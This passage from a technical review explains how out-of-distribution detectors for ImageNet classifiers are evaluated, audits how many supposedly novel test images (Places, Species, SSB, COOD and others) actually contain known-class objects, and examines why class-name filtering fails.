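# Known-class objects in out-of-distribution test sets: audits, effects on detector rankings, and cleaned replacements

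## How detectors of unknown classes are tested, and how a test set becomes contaminated

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an image shows none of the classes an image classifier learned in training. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" option, because it divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes and returns the most probable one for any image. Researchers therefore add a detector and test it on images that are supposed to contain no known class. Several popular test sets include many images that do contain one, and in the worst of them more than half do. When a detector correctly treats such an image as containing a known class, its answer is scored as an error.

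### Why a classifier needs a way to refuse

Most classifiers are built on the closed-world assumption that the images they receive in use will come from the same distribution as the training images. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two cases where this assumption fails. In one, a user uploads a selfie to an app that classifies food, and in the other, a self-driving car encounters an object that was not in its training data. The app should decline to name a dish, and the car should issue a warning and hand control to the driver. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) mentions a model that confidently classifies a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contained nothing like a crab.

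A classifier's confidence tends to drop on such inputs, but not reliably. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. They attributed much of this high confidence to the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores (its logits) into probabilities. The softmax uses exponentials, so a modest lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability.

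An in-distribution (ID) class, or known class, is one the classifier learned in training. An out-of-distribution (OOD) image contains no object of any known class, even in the background. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023), which audited the common test sets, uses this definition and argues that existing evaluations already depend on it. If "orange" is a known class, a few oranges behind an unfamiliar animal are enough to disqualify the image. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) describes recent work on "failure detection" that instead counts an image as ID when the model classifies it correctly and as OOD otherwise. Under that usage, an image's status changes with the model, so there is no fixed set of OOD images that could be contaminated.

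Test images can differ from the training data through semantic shift, where new classes appear, or covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the images look different. For a classifier that learned to recognise goldfish from photographs, a pencil sketch of a goldfish is a covariate shift, and a photograph of an animal outside its training classes is a semantic shift. If $x$ is an image and $y$ its class, covariate shift changes $P(x)$ but not $P(y \mid x)$, while semantic shift means that the training and test sets share no classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent, and a test set can easily contain both. OOD detection mostly targets semantic shift, since a good classifier ought to recognise the goldfish in the sketch. Medical imaging is one exception, because a cautious system there may do better to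 refuse any image unlike its training data.

Open-set recognition is closely related to OOD detection and requires a model to classify known classes accurately and reject unknown ones. Researchers traditionally build its test sets by splitting the classes of one dataset into known and unknown, whereas OOD detection tests pair one dataset with others. In both, the images used as unknowns must not contain known classes.

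### From an image to a score and a decision

An OOD detector is a classifier together with a score function $S$, which should be higher for ID images than for OOD images. The detector accepts an image $x$ as ID if $S(x) \geq \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. The threshold $\tau$ comes from ID images alone: the tester usually sets it so that the detector accepts 95% of them. (Some papers, Wang and colleagues' among them, define the score the other way up, which changes nothing once the sign is flipped.)

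The false positive rate at that threshold, FPR@95, is the share of OOD-labelled images that the detector accepts, so lower is better. Suppose a tester has 20 ID images and 10 OOD-labelled images, and sets $\tau$ at the second-lowest ID score, so that 19 of the 20 ID images pass. If 3 of the 10 OOD-labelled images also pass, FPR@95 is 30%. All 3 count as errors, even if some of them contain an object from a known class.

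The other common metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of false ones as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD-labelled image, with ties counting half. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two OOD-labelled images score 0.6 and 0.3. The ID image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred AUROC to plain accuracy because a detector can reach high accuracy by always guessing whichever group is larger. AUROC also doesn't require choosing a threshold, whereas FPR@95 depends on a single threshold set by the lowest-scoring ID images.

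What should the score be? The standard baseline, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class. With logits $o_1, \dots, o_K$ for $K$ known classes,

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_{c} \frac{e^{o_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{o_k}}.$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an MSP of about 0.94; logits of 1.5, 1 and 0.5 give about 0.51. MSP can work as a detector even when the confidences are inflated, because only their order matters. When Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier of the ten everyday classes in CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes, its average confidence on the scenes was 72%, yet AUROC was 0.95.

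Lee and colleagues (2018) proposed the Mahalanobis score in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. The score measures how far an image's features, the numbers the network computes just before the logits, lie from the mean features of the nearest known class. It scales each direction by how much the training images vary in it. Lee and colleagues argue that this catches images on which the softmax is confident merely because they lie far from any boundary between classes.

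ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the two kinds of information. It finds the subspace in which the training images' features mostly lie, measures how far a new image's features lie from that subspace, and rescales this distance into the logit of an extra, invented class. The softmax probability of this class indicates how likely the image is to be OOD. Wang and colleagues reported that, with one large network, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.91% over four test sets, against 86.62% for the best earlier method. In a later audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known-class objects in two of the four sets, ImageNet-O and a collection of textures, so the size of ViM's lead is uncertain.

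Mahalanobis distance and ViM are feature-based scores: they consult the features directly. MSP sees only the class outputs.

### Where the test images come from

Large-scale tests nearly always use the classes of ImageNet-1K as the known classes. Their names come from WordNet, a database of English words. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and links the concepts in a hierarchy from general to specific. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the example of "crane", which names two concepts, a bird and a machine, and so has two classes in ImageNet-1K.

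The full collection, usually called ImageNet-21K, has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. ImageNet-1K takes about 1.2 million of these images for its 1,000 classes (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021, *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses*). A further 50,000 validation images normally serve as the ID images in an OOD test. The organisers chose the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The classes may still have descendants in the larger collection, but the organisers ignored these for the challenge.

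ImageNet's labeling process also matters because each label shows only that one kind of object is in the picture, not what else is there. Automated tools first assigned a label from the text around a picture on the web. Paid workers then checked whether the labeled object was present, but they were not offered any alternative labels.

The OOD examples in a test usually come from a different dataset than the in-distribution examples. Hendrycks and Gimpel established this practice. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with repurposing existing datasets as OOD examples, at a time when the available test data were often poor or proprietary. The practice takes little effort and became common. For ImageNet-1K, researchers have used scene photographs from Places, close-ups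 of patterned surfaces from Textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-21K classes outside the 1,000.

Researchers who borrow an existing dataset as an OOD test set have mainly guarded against contamination by comparing class names. Yang, Zhou and colleagues warn in their survey that OOD datasets must not share labels with the ID dataset. The rule is sound but incomplete, because whether an image is OOD depends on the objects in it, and a dataset with entirely different labels can be full of known objects. Each image in Places, for example, has a single label for the whole scene, so the objects in the scene go unrecorded.

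The risk of contamination is also higher in more demanding tests, which use OOD images that resemble the known classes. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* that disjoint labels are easy to obtain for OOD images far from the known classes but much harder to guarantee for images like these.

### Two forms of contamination

Contamination is the presence of known-class objects in images that a test set labels OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues divide it into two forms.

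In categorical contamination, a whole source class is the same as a known class or a kind of it. The Places images used as an OOD test for ImageNet-1K come from 50 scene classes that the curators selected as absent from ImageNet-1K. One of these is "hayfield", but ImageNet-1K has a class "hay", and pictures of hayfields show hay. Comparing the class names as strings would miss this overlap. A person who considers what the names mean can catch it without opening any images, and can fix it by deleting the source class.

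Incidental contamination, in which an image from a novel class happens to contain a known object, is harder to catch. For example, the Textures collection has a class "striped", which is not an ImageNet-1K class, but some of its images show zebras, and "zebra" is a known class. The same thing happens when a plane appears in a picture of the sky or a table knife lies beside a plate. The zebra is the most difficult case because the same object belongs to both the novel class and the known one, so cropping out the background would not help. Finding such cases requires inspecting the images themselves with all 1,000 known classes in mind.

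Wang and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that choosing OOD images by class label is unreliable. They noticed that the texture "bubbly" overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble", and that many images in the Places test set and the similar SUN test set look just like ID images. To avoid this, they had people annotate a new test set image by image.

### How a right answer becomes a false positive

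A contaminated image may be labeled OOD in the test set but contain a zebra, which is a known class. The scoring program uses only the label, so it penalizes a detector for treating the image as in-distribution.

| What the image contains | Detector accepts it as ID | Detector rejects it as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| No known class | Wrong, and counts as a false positive | Right, and counts as a correct rejection |
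| A known object, under an OOD label | Right, but counts as a false positive | Wrong, but counts as a correct rejection |

The bottom row shows the basic error. Bitterwolf and colleagues call its left entry a false "false positive" and its right entry a false "true negative".

They illustrate it with two classifiers that both use MSP as the score: a Vision Transformer (ViT), which is a strong modern network, and a ResNet-50, which is older and weaker. For both, an MSP threshold of 38% accepts 95% of ID images. One picture shows a pole beside an empty desert road. "Pole" is a known class, and the ViT identifies it with high confidence, but the evaluation counts this as a mistake. The ResNet-50's score stays below 38% for every class, which counts as a correct rejection. Another picture shows a flying fox, a large bat that is outside the 1,000 classes, with oranges in the background. The ViT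 recognizes the oranges. The ResNet-50 wrongly guesses "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is so low that this also counts as a correct rejection.

Under the strict definition, the ViT was right to accept the flying fox image. A user might still want a warning about the unfamiliar animal, even with oranges in the picture, and by that standard the ViT missed something. Either way, the image doesn't belong in an OOD test set, because an image whose correct response is disputed can't show which detector is better. Accepting a contaminated image is also weaker evidence of skill than these examples suggest. A detector may accept one because the classifier is confident in a wrong class, and the table above would still count that as correct.

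Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a contaminated test set is not future-proof, even if it does little harm now because many of the stray objects are small or half hidden and current models overlook them. Once a better model spots such an object, the evaluation will record the improvement as a failure. The penalty therefore grows with a classifier's ability to find known objects in cluttered pictures, which is what ImageNet classifiers are built to do. Even a perfect detector would record a false positive rate above zero, because it would accept every contaminated image.

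## Checking images by eye: how much of each ImageNet test set is contaminated

How far above zero that rate would lie depends on how many contaminated images a test set holds, and the most direct way to find out is to look at the images. Bitterwolf and colleagues did this in 2023 for eleven test sets that researchers use with ImageNet-1K. From each set they drew 400 images at random and searched every image for objects from any of the 1,000 known classes. They sorted the images into contaminated, clean and unclear, dropped the unclear ones, and reported the share

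$$p = \frac{\text{contaminated}}{\text{contaminated} + \text{clean}}.$$

By their account the unclear images made up at most 6.7% of a sample, with the maximum in Places.

| Test set | Source of the images | Share with a known object |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Places365, a collection of scene photographs | 59.5% |
| Species | iNaturalist, a project that collects photographs of wildlife | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K | 53.4% |
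| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K | 41.6% |
| COOD | ImageNet-21K | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | ImageNet-21K | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | ImageNet challenge of 2010 | 26.9% |
| Textures | Photographs of patterned objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K | 20.2% |
| Textures without four classes | As above | 20.0% |
| OpenImage-O | OpenImages, a large public image collection | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | iNaturalist | 2.5% |

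SSB is the 2022 Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has an easy half and a hard half with 1,000 classes each. The 360 open-set classes are those that the ImageNet challenge used in 2010 but not in 2012. The 2012 classes became ImageNet-1K. Textures has two rows because many papers use a version from which Wang and colleagues had already deleted four classes.

In nine of the eleven sets, at least a fifth of the images contain a known object, and in three sets more than half do. Overlap between the class lists affects the six sets taken from ImageNet's own larger collections. The other five come from elsewhere and include both the most and the least contaminated sets in the table.

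### Collecting test images outside ImageNet

Huang and Li's 2021 Places test set has 9,822 images, and the hayfields are only one of the overlaps their selection missed. Cornfields show corn, a known class, and lagoons fall under the known classes "seashore" and "lakeshore". Other scene classes have names that don't suggest an overlap, but their pictures show mostly known objects. "Underwater" is full of coral reefs and scuba divers, and "ocean" is full of seashores.

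Using scene photographs in out-of-distribution test sets was risky for two reasons. ImageNet-1K has classes for scenery as well as for dogs and household objects, so a wide shot of a landscape can match a known class as a whole. The shot can also include objects from known classes, such as the pole beside the desert road.

Species was nearly as contaminated, despite a stricter filter. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it in 2022 as a test for classifiers trained on all of ImageNet-21K. They collected about 700,000 iNaturalist photographs of 1,316 species, chosen because ImageNet-21K did not include them. ImageNet-1K is a subset of ImageNet-21K, so these species should be absent from it too.

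ImageNet often names things at a more general level than a biologist would. Fungi, the largest of the ten groups in Species, largely coincides with the known class "mushroom". A search of ImageNet's class list for a particular species of mushroom may well find nothing, but a photograph of that species still shows a mushroom. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of the species outside Fungi also belong to known classes. Searching 21,000 names instead of 1,000 doesn't help with this, because it still doesn't check whether the species is a kind of something on the list.

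Species does contain plenty of usable material. Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of the 64 classes in NINCO, their clean test set, from Species.

The plant set is a good comparison because it has the same curators as Places and comes from the same website as Species. Huang and Li selected 110 plant species from an iNaturalist dataset and took 10,000 images of them. Only 2.5% of the audited sample contained a known object, so neither the curators nor the website can explain why Places and Species are so much more contaminated.

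The plant set is most likely nearly free of contamination because of its subject matter. *GHOST* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a method for open-set recognition, describes the classes of ImageNet-1K as largely animals and manufactured objects, with some natural structures, foods and plants. A random plant species therefore has few known classes to fall under, and a photograph taken to identify a plant probably shows little else. But images that are far from every known class are also easy to reject, so the plant set doesn't test a detector very hard. Bitterwolf and colleagues call it fairly easy. With a ViT and the MSP score, they found that about 9% of the clean plant images passed as ID, against 38% of the clean Places images.

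Textures has 5,640 images in 47 classes, each defined by a pattern. Incidental contamination is likely because a pattern has to be on something, and the class "striped" can include any striped object. Wang and colleagues deleted four classes whose names match known ones: "bubbly" (bubble), "honeycombed" (honeycomb), "cobwebbed" (spider web) and "spiralled" (spiral). Without them, the contaminated share falls from 25.6% to 20.0%. These percentages are consistent with a fall from 99 contaminated images to 72 in the audited sample. Deleting classes by name therefore removed about a quarter of the contaminated images but left others, including the zebras.

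Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O by having people screen the test images of OpenImages one by one, keeping the 17,632 that the labellers judged to be OOD. Its contaminated share is 4.9%, less than a tenth of the share in Places or Species. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that the 1,000 known classes cover a fair portion of what appears in any general image collection, so the labellers probably had a lot to remove. How much they removed is a guess, because the audit has no figure for the collection before the screening.

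Even so, about one image in twenty got past them. If the sample is typical, about 860 images in OpenImage-O contain a known object. A person checking photographs against 1,000 remembered classes will overlook some objects, which also limits the audit.

### Deciding whether a known object is present

Before counting contaminated images, the auditors had to decide what each known class includes. The answer isn't always obvious, because the WordNet concept behind a class can have several keywords that are synonyms only in some contexts. The makers of ImageNet searched the web with variations of every keyword, so many images in a class fit one of its keywords but not all of them.

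The keywords for the known class orangutan are "orangutan", "orang", "orangutang" and "Pongo pygmaeus". The Latin name refers only to the Bornean orangutan, which excludes the Sumatran orangutan. But anyone would call a Sumatran orangutan an orangutan, and pictures of it could easily be among the training images, so it is unclear whether a detector should accept it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues treat ambiguous images differently when building a new test set than when auditing existing ones. They admit an image to a new test set only if it fits none of the keywords of any known class, which excludes the Sumatran orangutan. In their audit, they placed images that fit some but not all of a class's keywords in an unclear group, which had no effect on the percentages. A stricter audit would have counted the Sumatran orangutan as contamination.

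Other cases look doubtful but have a definite answer. A northern elephant seal resembles a sea lion, which is a known class, but the two differ by several biological criteria, including the external ears that elephant seals lack. The elephant seal is therefore OOD, and a detector that accepts it as a known class has made a mistake.

To decide such cases, the auditors used WordNet's short definitions, along with dictionary definitions of the keywords and of the source datasets' labels. When these did not settle the matter, they turned to sources such as Wikipedia. The rule therefore separates classes by meaning rather than appearance. That seems right for a test of semantic shift, since a demanding test should include pairs of similar-looking classes. It also means that the auditor sometimes has to see a difference that ordinary labellers miss. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD,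 give the example of violins and violas. If labellers can't tell the two apart, pictures of violins, a known class, will end up in the viola class, which is novel by definition.

### How precise the percentages are

A sample of 400 images leaves some room for chance. For SSB-hard, with 41.6% contaminated, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.416 \times 0.584}{400}} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 5 percentage points either way. The true share for the whole set probably lies between 37% and 46%. For the other sets with a share between 20% and 60%, the margin is 4 to 5 points or slightly more. For OpenImage-O the plausible range runs from about 3.2% to 7.5%, and for the plants from about 1.4% to 4.6%.

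These margins are small enough to support the main finding, since sampling error could not make a clean set appear 40% contaminated, but they are too wide to compare sets with similar rates. Places and Species differ by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance, so the table doesn't show that Places is more contaminated. The ranges for OpenImage-O and the plants also overlap.

The sample is also too small to show which classes are the most contaminated. For Places, 400 images is about eight per class. Each half of SSB has 1,000 classes, so most of them contributed one image or none. The audit gives a good estimate of contamination for a whole test set, but repairing SSB by deleting its worst classes would require inspecting it again.

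The unclear images add more uncertainty than the 6.7% ceiling suggests, because that ceiling can't be right for every set. If it were, the percentages in the table would leave at least 2,755 clean images across the eleven sets. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein provide 2,715 in *NINCO*, the code and data release that accompanies the audit.

The detailed results in the audit's appendix can be used to work out how many images in each set had no clear verdict. Each false positive rate on a cleaned sample is a fraction of its clean images, so several rates together indicate how many clean images there were. For SSB-hard, rates such as 32.2%, 51.4% and 71.2% fit a total of 208. The same calculation for all eleven sets gives counts that add up to exactly 2,715, which supports the method. If 208 clean images make up 58.4% of those with a verdict, 148 were contaminated and the remaining 44 of the 400 were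 unclear, or 11%. SSB-easy works out at 151 clean images, 173 contaminated and 76 unclear, or 19%.

The ceiling does seem to hold for the sets from outside ImageNet and for ImageNet-O. It fails for the other sets built from ImageNet classes, where between a tenth and a fifth of the images were too doubtful to call. How much this matters depends on what those images really show:

| Test set | Reported share | If every unclear image were clean | If every unclear image were contaminated |
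|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 43% | 62% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 37% | 48% |

Neither extreme is likely, but the spread for SSB-easy is about twice as wide as the sampling error. The claim that more than half of the sample was contaminated is therefore better supported for Places and Species than for SSB-easy. Going by the numbers, the Species sample had no unclear images, and the share in Places stays above 55% even if every unclear image was clean. In both halves of SSB, more than a third of the sample was contaminated, however the unclear images are counted.

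### Who judged the images, and who has checked the result

The authors inspected the images themselves instead of hiring anyone. The NINCO paper defends this choice, arguing that authors can research each ambiguous case and decide similar cases in the same way, whereas most dataset makers leave the cleaning to paid online workers or students. This argument has some merit, since a worker paid by the image is unlikely to research details such as an elephant seal's ears.

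But a small team can label images consistently even if independent judges would disagree with its labels, and Bitterwolf and colleagues report no figure for agreement. This matters most for known classes with vague boundaries. Most people would agree about a zebra, but they might disagree about how much shore a picture of the ocean must include to count as a "seashore", or whether any upright post is a "pole". Places has many such images. If one judge applied "seashore" generously, the reported share of contaminated images in Places would go up, and readers would have no way to notice.

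The judges also had a stake in the outcome, since the same paper offers NINCO as a replacement for the datasets it criticises. There is no sign that this affected their verdicts, and their treatment of the orangutan favours the older datasets. Still, a count by people who weren't proposing a replacement would be more convincing.

Oversights have the opposite effect, making the reported share of contaminated images lower than the true one. Nobody can comfortably keep 1,000 classes in mind, so when the authors cleaned images for NINCO, they displayed a ViT's five best guesses next to each one as a reminder. They describe this aid for NINCO but not for the audit. If they audited without it, they probably missed some known objects, and if they used it, the objects they missed would tend to be ones the ViT missed too.

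The general conclusion would hold even if the judges made many mistakes. If a quarter of the SSB-hard images they called contaminated were in fact clean, the contaminated share would drop from 41.6% to about 31%, which is still far too much for a test set that is supposed to have none. The exact percentages in the table are less certain, since even a few disputed images could change the decimals.

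Anyone can search the 2,715 released images for known-class objects that the authors overlooked. The release is less useful for finding images they wrongly removed, because it contains only the ones they kept.

Later papers have mostly cited the audit rather than repeated it. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite Bitterwolf and colleagues for contamination "shown to distort the popular sets". *ICONIC-444* (2026), which presents a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images for OOD research, cites the same work when it lists categorical and incidental contamination as known defects of the ImageNet benchmark. These citations show that the finding is widely accepted, but they don't make the percentages any more certain.

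Wang and colleagues support the audit to some extent, having complained about Places a year earlier. They gave no percentages, but they had no stake in promoting NINCO.

At least one later paper stops short of endorsing NINCO's finding. In the supplement to *GHOST*, Rabinowitz and colleagues mention older datasets "in which NINCO alleged contamination", then test their method on Places, Textures and the iNaturalist plants. "Alleged" is too cautious for categorical contamination, because anyone can confirm that a hayfield contains hay, or that a fungus with a cap and a stem is a mushroom, without trusting the auditors. The word would be fair for the exact percentages, which depend on one team's judgement.

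Rabinowitz and colleagues' choice of which datasets to treat with caution is also odd. They move Places, Textures and the plants to the supplement, but use both halves of SSB in their main comparison without a similar warning. In the audit, 53.4% of SSB-easy images were contaminated, compared with 2.5% of the plant images.

### Whether an object in the background should count

A reader could accept every observation in the audit and still reject its definition of an ID image. The audit counts a photograph of a flying fox, an animal outside the known classes, as ID because there are a few oranges behind it. Most people asked what the picture shows would say a bat. The reader could therefore argue that the audit inflates its figures by counting objects that hardly anyone would notice.

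Bitterwolf and colleagues reply that existing evaluations already assume the strict definition, and that a test set with known objects in its backgrounds is not future-proof. Their argument works well if a detector is meant to let through any image in which the classifier can recognize an object from one of its classes.

The reply is weaker if the detector's purpose is to flag unfamiliar things. A future model that detects both the bat and the oranges should then reject the image because of the bat, and it would be correct to count acceptance as an error. The disagreement is about what a detector is for, so counting known-class objects in the images can't settle it.

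However, this objection applies to only some of the contaminated images. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe three ways in which a known object can appear in an image from a novel class. It may be in the background, a prominent part of the scene, or the very object that the label describes. The objection applies to the oranges behind the bat, but not to a zebra in the class "striped", where the zebra is the subject of the picture, or to mushrooms in Species or hay in a hayfield.

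The audit does not report how many contaminated images have a known object only in the background, so the effect of a more lenient definition is unknown. If, for example, half of the contaminated images in SSB-hard were of this kind and counted as clean, the contaminated share would fall to about 21%, roughly the same as ImageNet-O's under the strict rule.

A lenient definition would also need a rule for what counts as background. This is easy to decide for a portrait of an animal, but in a picture from the class "table knife" with a plate beside the knife, it is hard to say why the knife should count and the plate should not. Many scene photographs have no main object. In the picture of the desert road, for example, the pole is almost the only object. An auditor who ignored background objects would have to make this judgment hundreds of times, and would probably end up with more unclear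 images than Bitterwolf and colleagues did.

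## Comparing class lists: why different names do not give different images

Six of the audited test sets use images from ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-1K. These images were treated as OOD only because their labels differ from the ImageNet-1K class names.

This shortcut has the advantage that the ImageNet team collected the leftover classes in the same way as the known ones, so the pictures differ in subject but hardly in style. A detector might reject a Places image merely because a wide landscape looks unlike a typical ImageNet picture, which wouldn't show that it can recognise a new class. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, gave this as their reason for building ImageNet-O from the larger collection.

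Two of the six sets rely on little more than the shortcut. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) proposed a replacement for the softmax that can return "unknown", and tested it on 15,000 images from the 360 open-set classes. ImageNet-1K-OOD comes from *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022), a paper about training sets in which a few classes have most of the images. The set has 50,000 images from 1,000 classes, sampled at random from the part of ImageNet-21K outside the known classes.

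Comparing class lists assumes that if a dataset has no label for an object, its images don't contain that object. Such comparisons cannot detect incidental contamination, and in practice they also miss a good deal of categorical contamination.

### How a new name can hide a known object

The simplest cases are leftover classes that are parents or children of a known class in the WordNet hierarchy. Yang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-OOD, point out that ImageNet-O contains images of "pastry dough" although "dough" is a known class. Bitterwolf and colleagues found "rainbow lorikeet" in SSB, where "lorikeet" is known, and "king vulture" in ImageNet-1K-OOD, where "vulture" is known. Every correctly labelled image in such a child class shows an object that also belongs to the known class.

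Parent classes are less clear-cut. "Brown bear" is a known class and "bear" is not, but you can't tell from the label "bear" whether a picture shows a brown bear.

A short program can remove every ancestor and descendant of a known class, provided WordNet records the relationship. But WordNet sometimes has two entries for what is in practice one thing. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, found two separate classes for "hen", one inside ImageNet-1K and one outside it. Bitterwolf and colleagues pair "pickle" with the known class "cucumber", and "analytical balance" with "scale". They also found "organ pipe" among the 360 open-set classes, although "organ" is a known class. The program would leave "organ pipe" in because an organ pipe is a part of an organ rather than a kind of organ, even though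 a photograph of organ pipes is also a photograph of an organ.

Other classes overlap even though neither is above the other in WordNet's hierarchy. WordNet has classes for both a dog's job and its breed, so the same dog can belong to one of each. "Police dog" is neither a parent nor a child of any breed, but according to Bitterwolf and colleagues its pictures mostly show German shepherds, which are a known class. They also report that the pictures for "alley cat" show cats that belong to one or another of the known cat classes. Yang and colleagues add "herbivore", whose pictures include cattle, which they count as known. WordNet doesn't place cattle under herbivores, so a program that follows its links would miss this overlap, though a person would notice it from the class name.

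Classes that merely look alike need more care, because some of them belong in a good test. Galil and colleagues keep the viceroy butterfly as OOD even though the monarch, which looks almost identical, is a known class. A black line across the viceroy's hindwing distinguishes the two. All 525 classifiers in their study labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs. If classes are separated by meaning, as in the 2023 audit, these are errors, provided the pictures show viceroys. But a labeller who didn't know about the black line could easily have approved a picture of a monarch as a viceroy, and the classifiers that labelled it a monarch would be right.

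Yang and colleagues describe three pairs in which this kind of doubt is serious, each for its own reason:

- **Viola and violin.** The two differ visibly only in size, so labellers probably mixed some of them up.
- **Aqualung and scuba diver.** Nearly all the pictures in both classes show a diver wearing an aqualung. The label "aqualung" is correct, but a known object is in the picture anyway.
- **Basin and lakeside.** The concepts differ, but many of the pictures would fit either label equally well.

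Distance in the WordNet tree does not help identify the last two. An aqualung is equipment and a diver is a person, so the two classes are far apart in the tree.

Galil and colleagues' own test set, COOD, shows how far a careful comparison of class lists can get. They removed the known classes, all their ancestors and descendants, and duplicates such as the second "hen". They also removed classes that form one object with a known class or are part of it, and give the example of "pool table", whose pictures usually include the known class "pool ball". These steps cover most of the failures above. Yet 38.2% of the audited COOD images contained a known object, which is no better than the 32.1% for ImageNet-1K-OOD, where the makers chose classes at random. (The gap between the two is small enough to be chance.)

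Some of the remaining contamination came from the classes themselves. "Orange" is a known class, and COOD still had a class with the keywords "orange" and "orange tree". WordNet treats the tree and the fruit as separate concepts, but pictures of orange trees tend to show oranges. COOD also still included "basin". The filtering presumably removed some contamination, but the amount is unknown because the audit has no figure for the images before filtering.

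### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze, Han and colleagues proposed SSB in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) because they thought existing tests of open-set recognition were too small and too vague about what makes a class new. In one such test, researchers trained a classifier on four CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplane, automobile, ship and truck, and checked whether it rejected images of CIFAR-100 classes, such as bee, porcupine and baby. A classifier might reject these images because they show a new kind of thing, or because their colours and textures differ from those of the training images. Vaze and colleagues wanted a benchmark that isolates the first cause, semantic novelty.

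They illustrate the vagueness with a classifier trained on two classes, Labrador and British Shorthair. A poodle is a new class if the classes are meant as breeds, but not if they are meant as dogs and cats, and two training classes are too few to tell which is meant.

SSB has four parts. The ImageNet part, which is what later papers on ImageNet detectors usually mean by SSB, uses the 1,000 known classes and two sets of 1,000 novel classes, one "easy" and one "hard", with 50,000 images each. The novel classes come from a version of ImageNet-21K from which Ridnik and colleagues had removed the smallest classes, leaving about 11,000. To rank the candidates, Vaze and colleagues counted the steps $d(u,k)$ along the WordNet tree from each candidate class $u$ to each known class $k$, and added them up:

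$$D(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{1000} d(u,k).$$

Classes with a large total supplied the easy set, and classes with a small total supplied the hard one.

Under this rule, a contaminated class can count as easy to reject, because a very close match with one known class barely affects a sum over 1,000 classes. Suppose there are only ten known classes, nine dog breeds and "dough". The class "pastry dough" is one step from "dough" and ten steps from each breed, for a total of 91. A new dog breed is two steps from each known breed and nine from "dough", for a total of 27. Pastry dough therefore counts as much easier to reject than the new breed, even though every picture of it shows dough, a known class that no detector should reject.

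The other three parts of SSB use specialised collections of birds, cars and aircraft. Here Vaze and colleagues looked at the most similar known class instead of the sum over all of them, at least for the birds:

- **Birds.** Each picture comes with a record of 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues worked out how often each attribute occurs in each species and compared the resulting profiles. Of the 200 species, 100 are known, and the rest are easy, medium or hard according to their similarity to the closest known species. The authors tried a million random choices of known species and kept the one that gave the hardest test.
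- **Cars.** The class names give make, model, body type and year. A hard novel class might differ from a known one only in its year, while an easy one shares the make but not the model. The authors call this the most troublesome of the collections, because similar names don't always mean similar-looking cars.
- **Aircraft.** Easy classes come from manufacturers with no known aircraft. Medium ones share a manufacturer with a known class, and hard ones share a family, as two variants of the Airbus A330 do.

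SSB's bird, car and aircraft collections should be much less prone to contamination. A bird belongs to only one species, so it can't be in two classes named for different species. ImageNet's classes can overlap, since one animal can be both a police dog and a German shepherd. The pictures could still have wrong labels or show a second bird in the background. Bitterwolf and colleagues audited only the ImageNet part of SSB, so they didn't check for these problems, and their percentages don't apply to the birds, cars and aircraft.

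Elsewhere in the same study, Vaze and colleagues took overlap into account when choosing a starting network. Researchers usually start training on such specialised collections from a network already trained on ImageNet. Because ImageNet contains some of the same classes, Vaze and colleagues instead started from one trained without labels on Places.

The audit found the easy ImageNet set more contaminated than the hard one (53.4% against 41.6%). This is odd, because novel classes close to the known ones seem more likely to overlap with them. The summed distance may be part of the reason, since it can put a child of an isolated known class into the easy set. Classes far from most animals and manufactured objects may also have busier pictures, with more room for stray objects. Both explanations are guesses, because the audit doesn't break its counts down by class.

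### Whether better classifiers are still better at rejecting new classes

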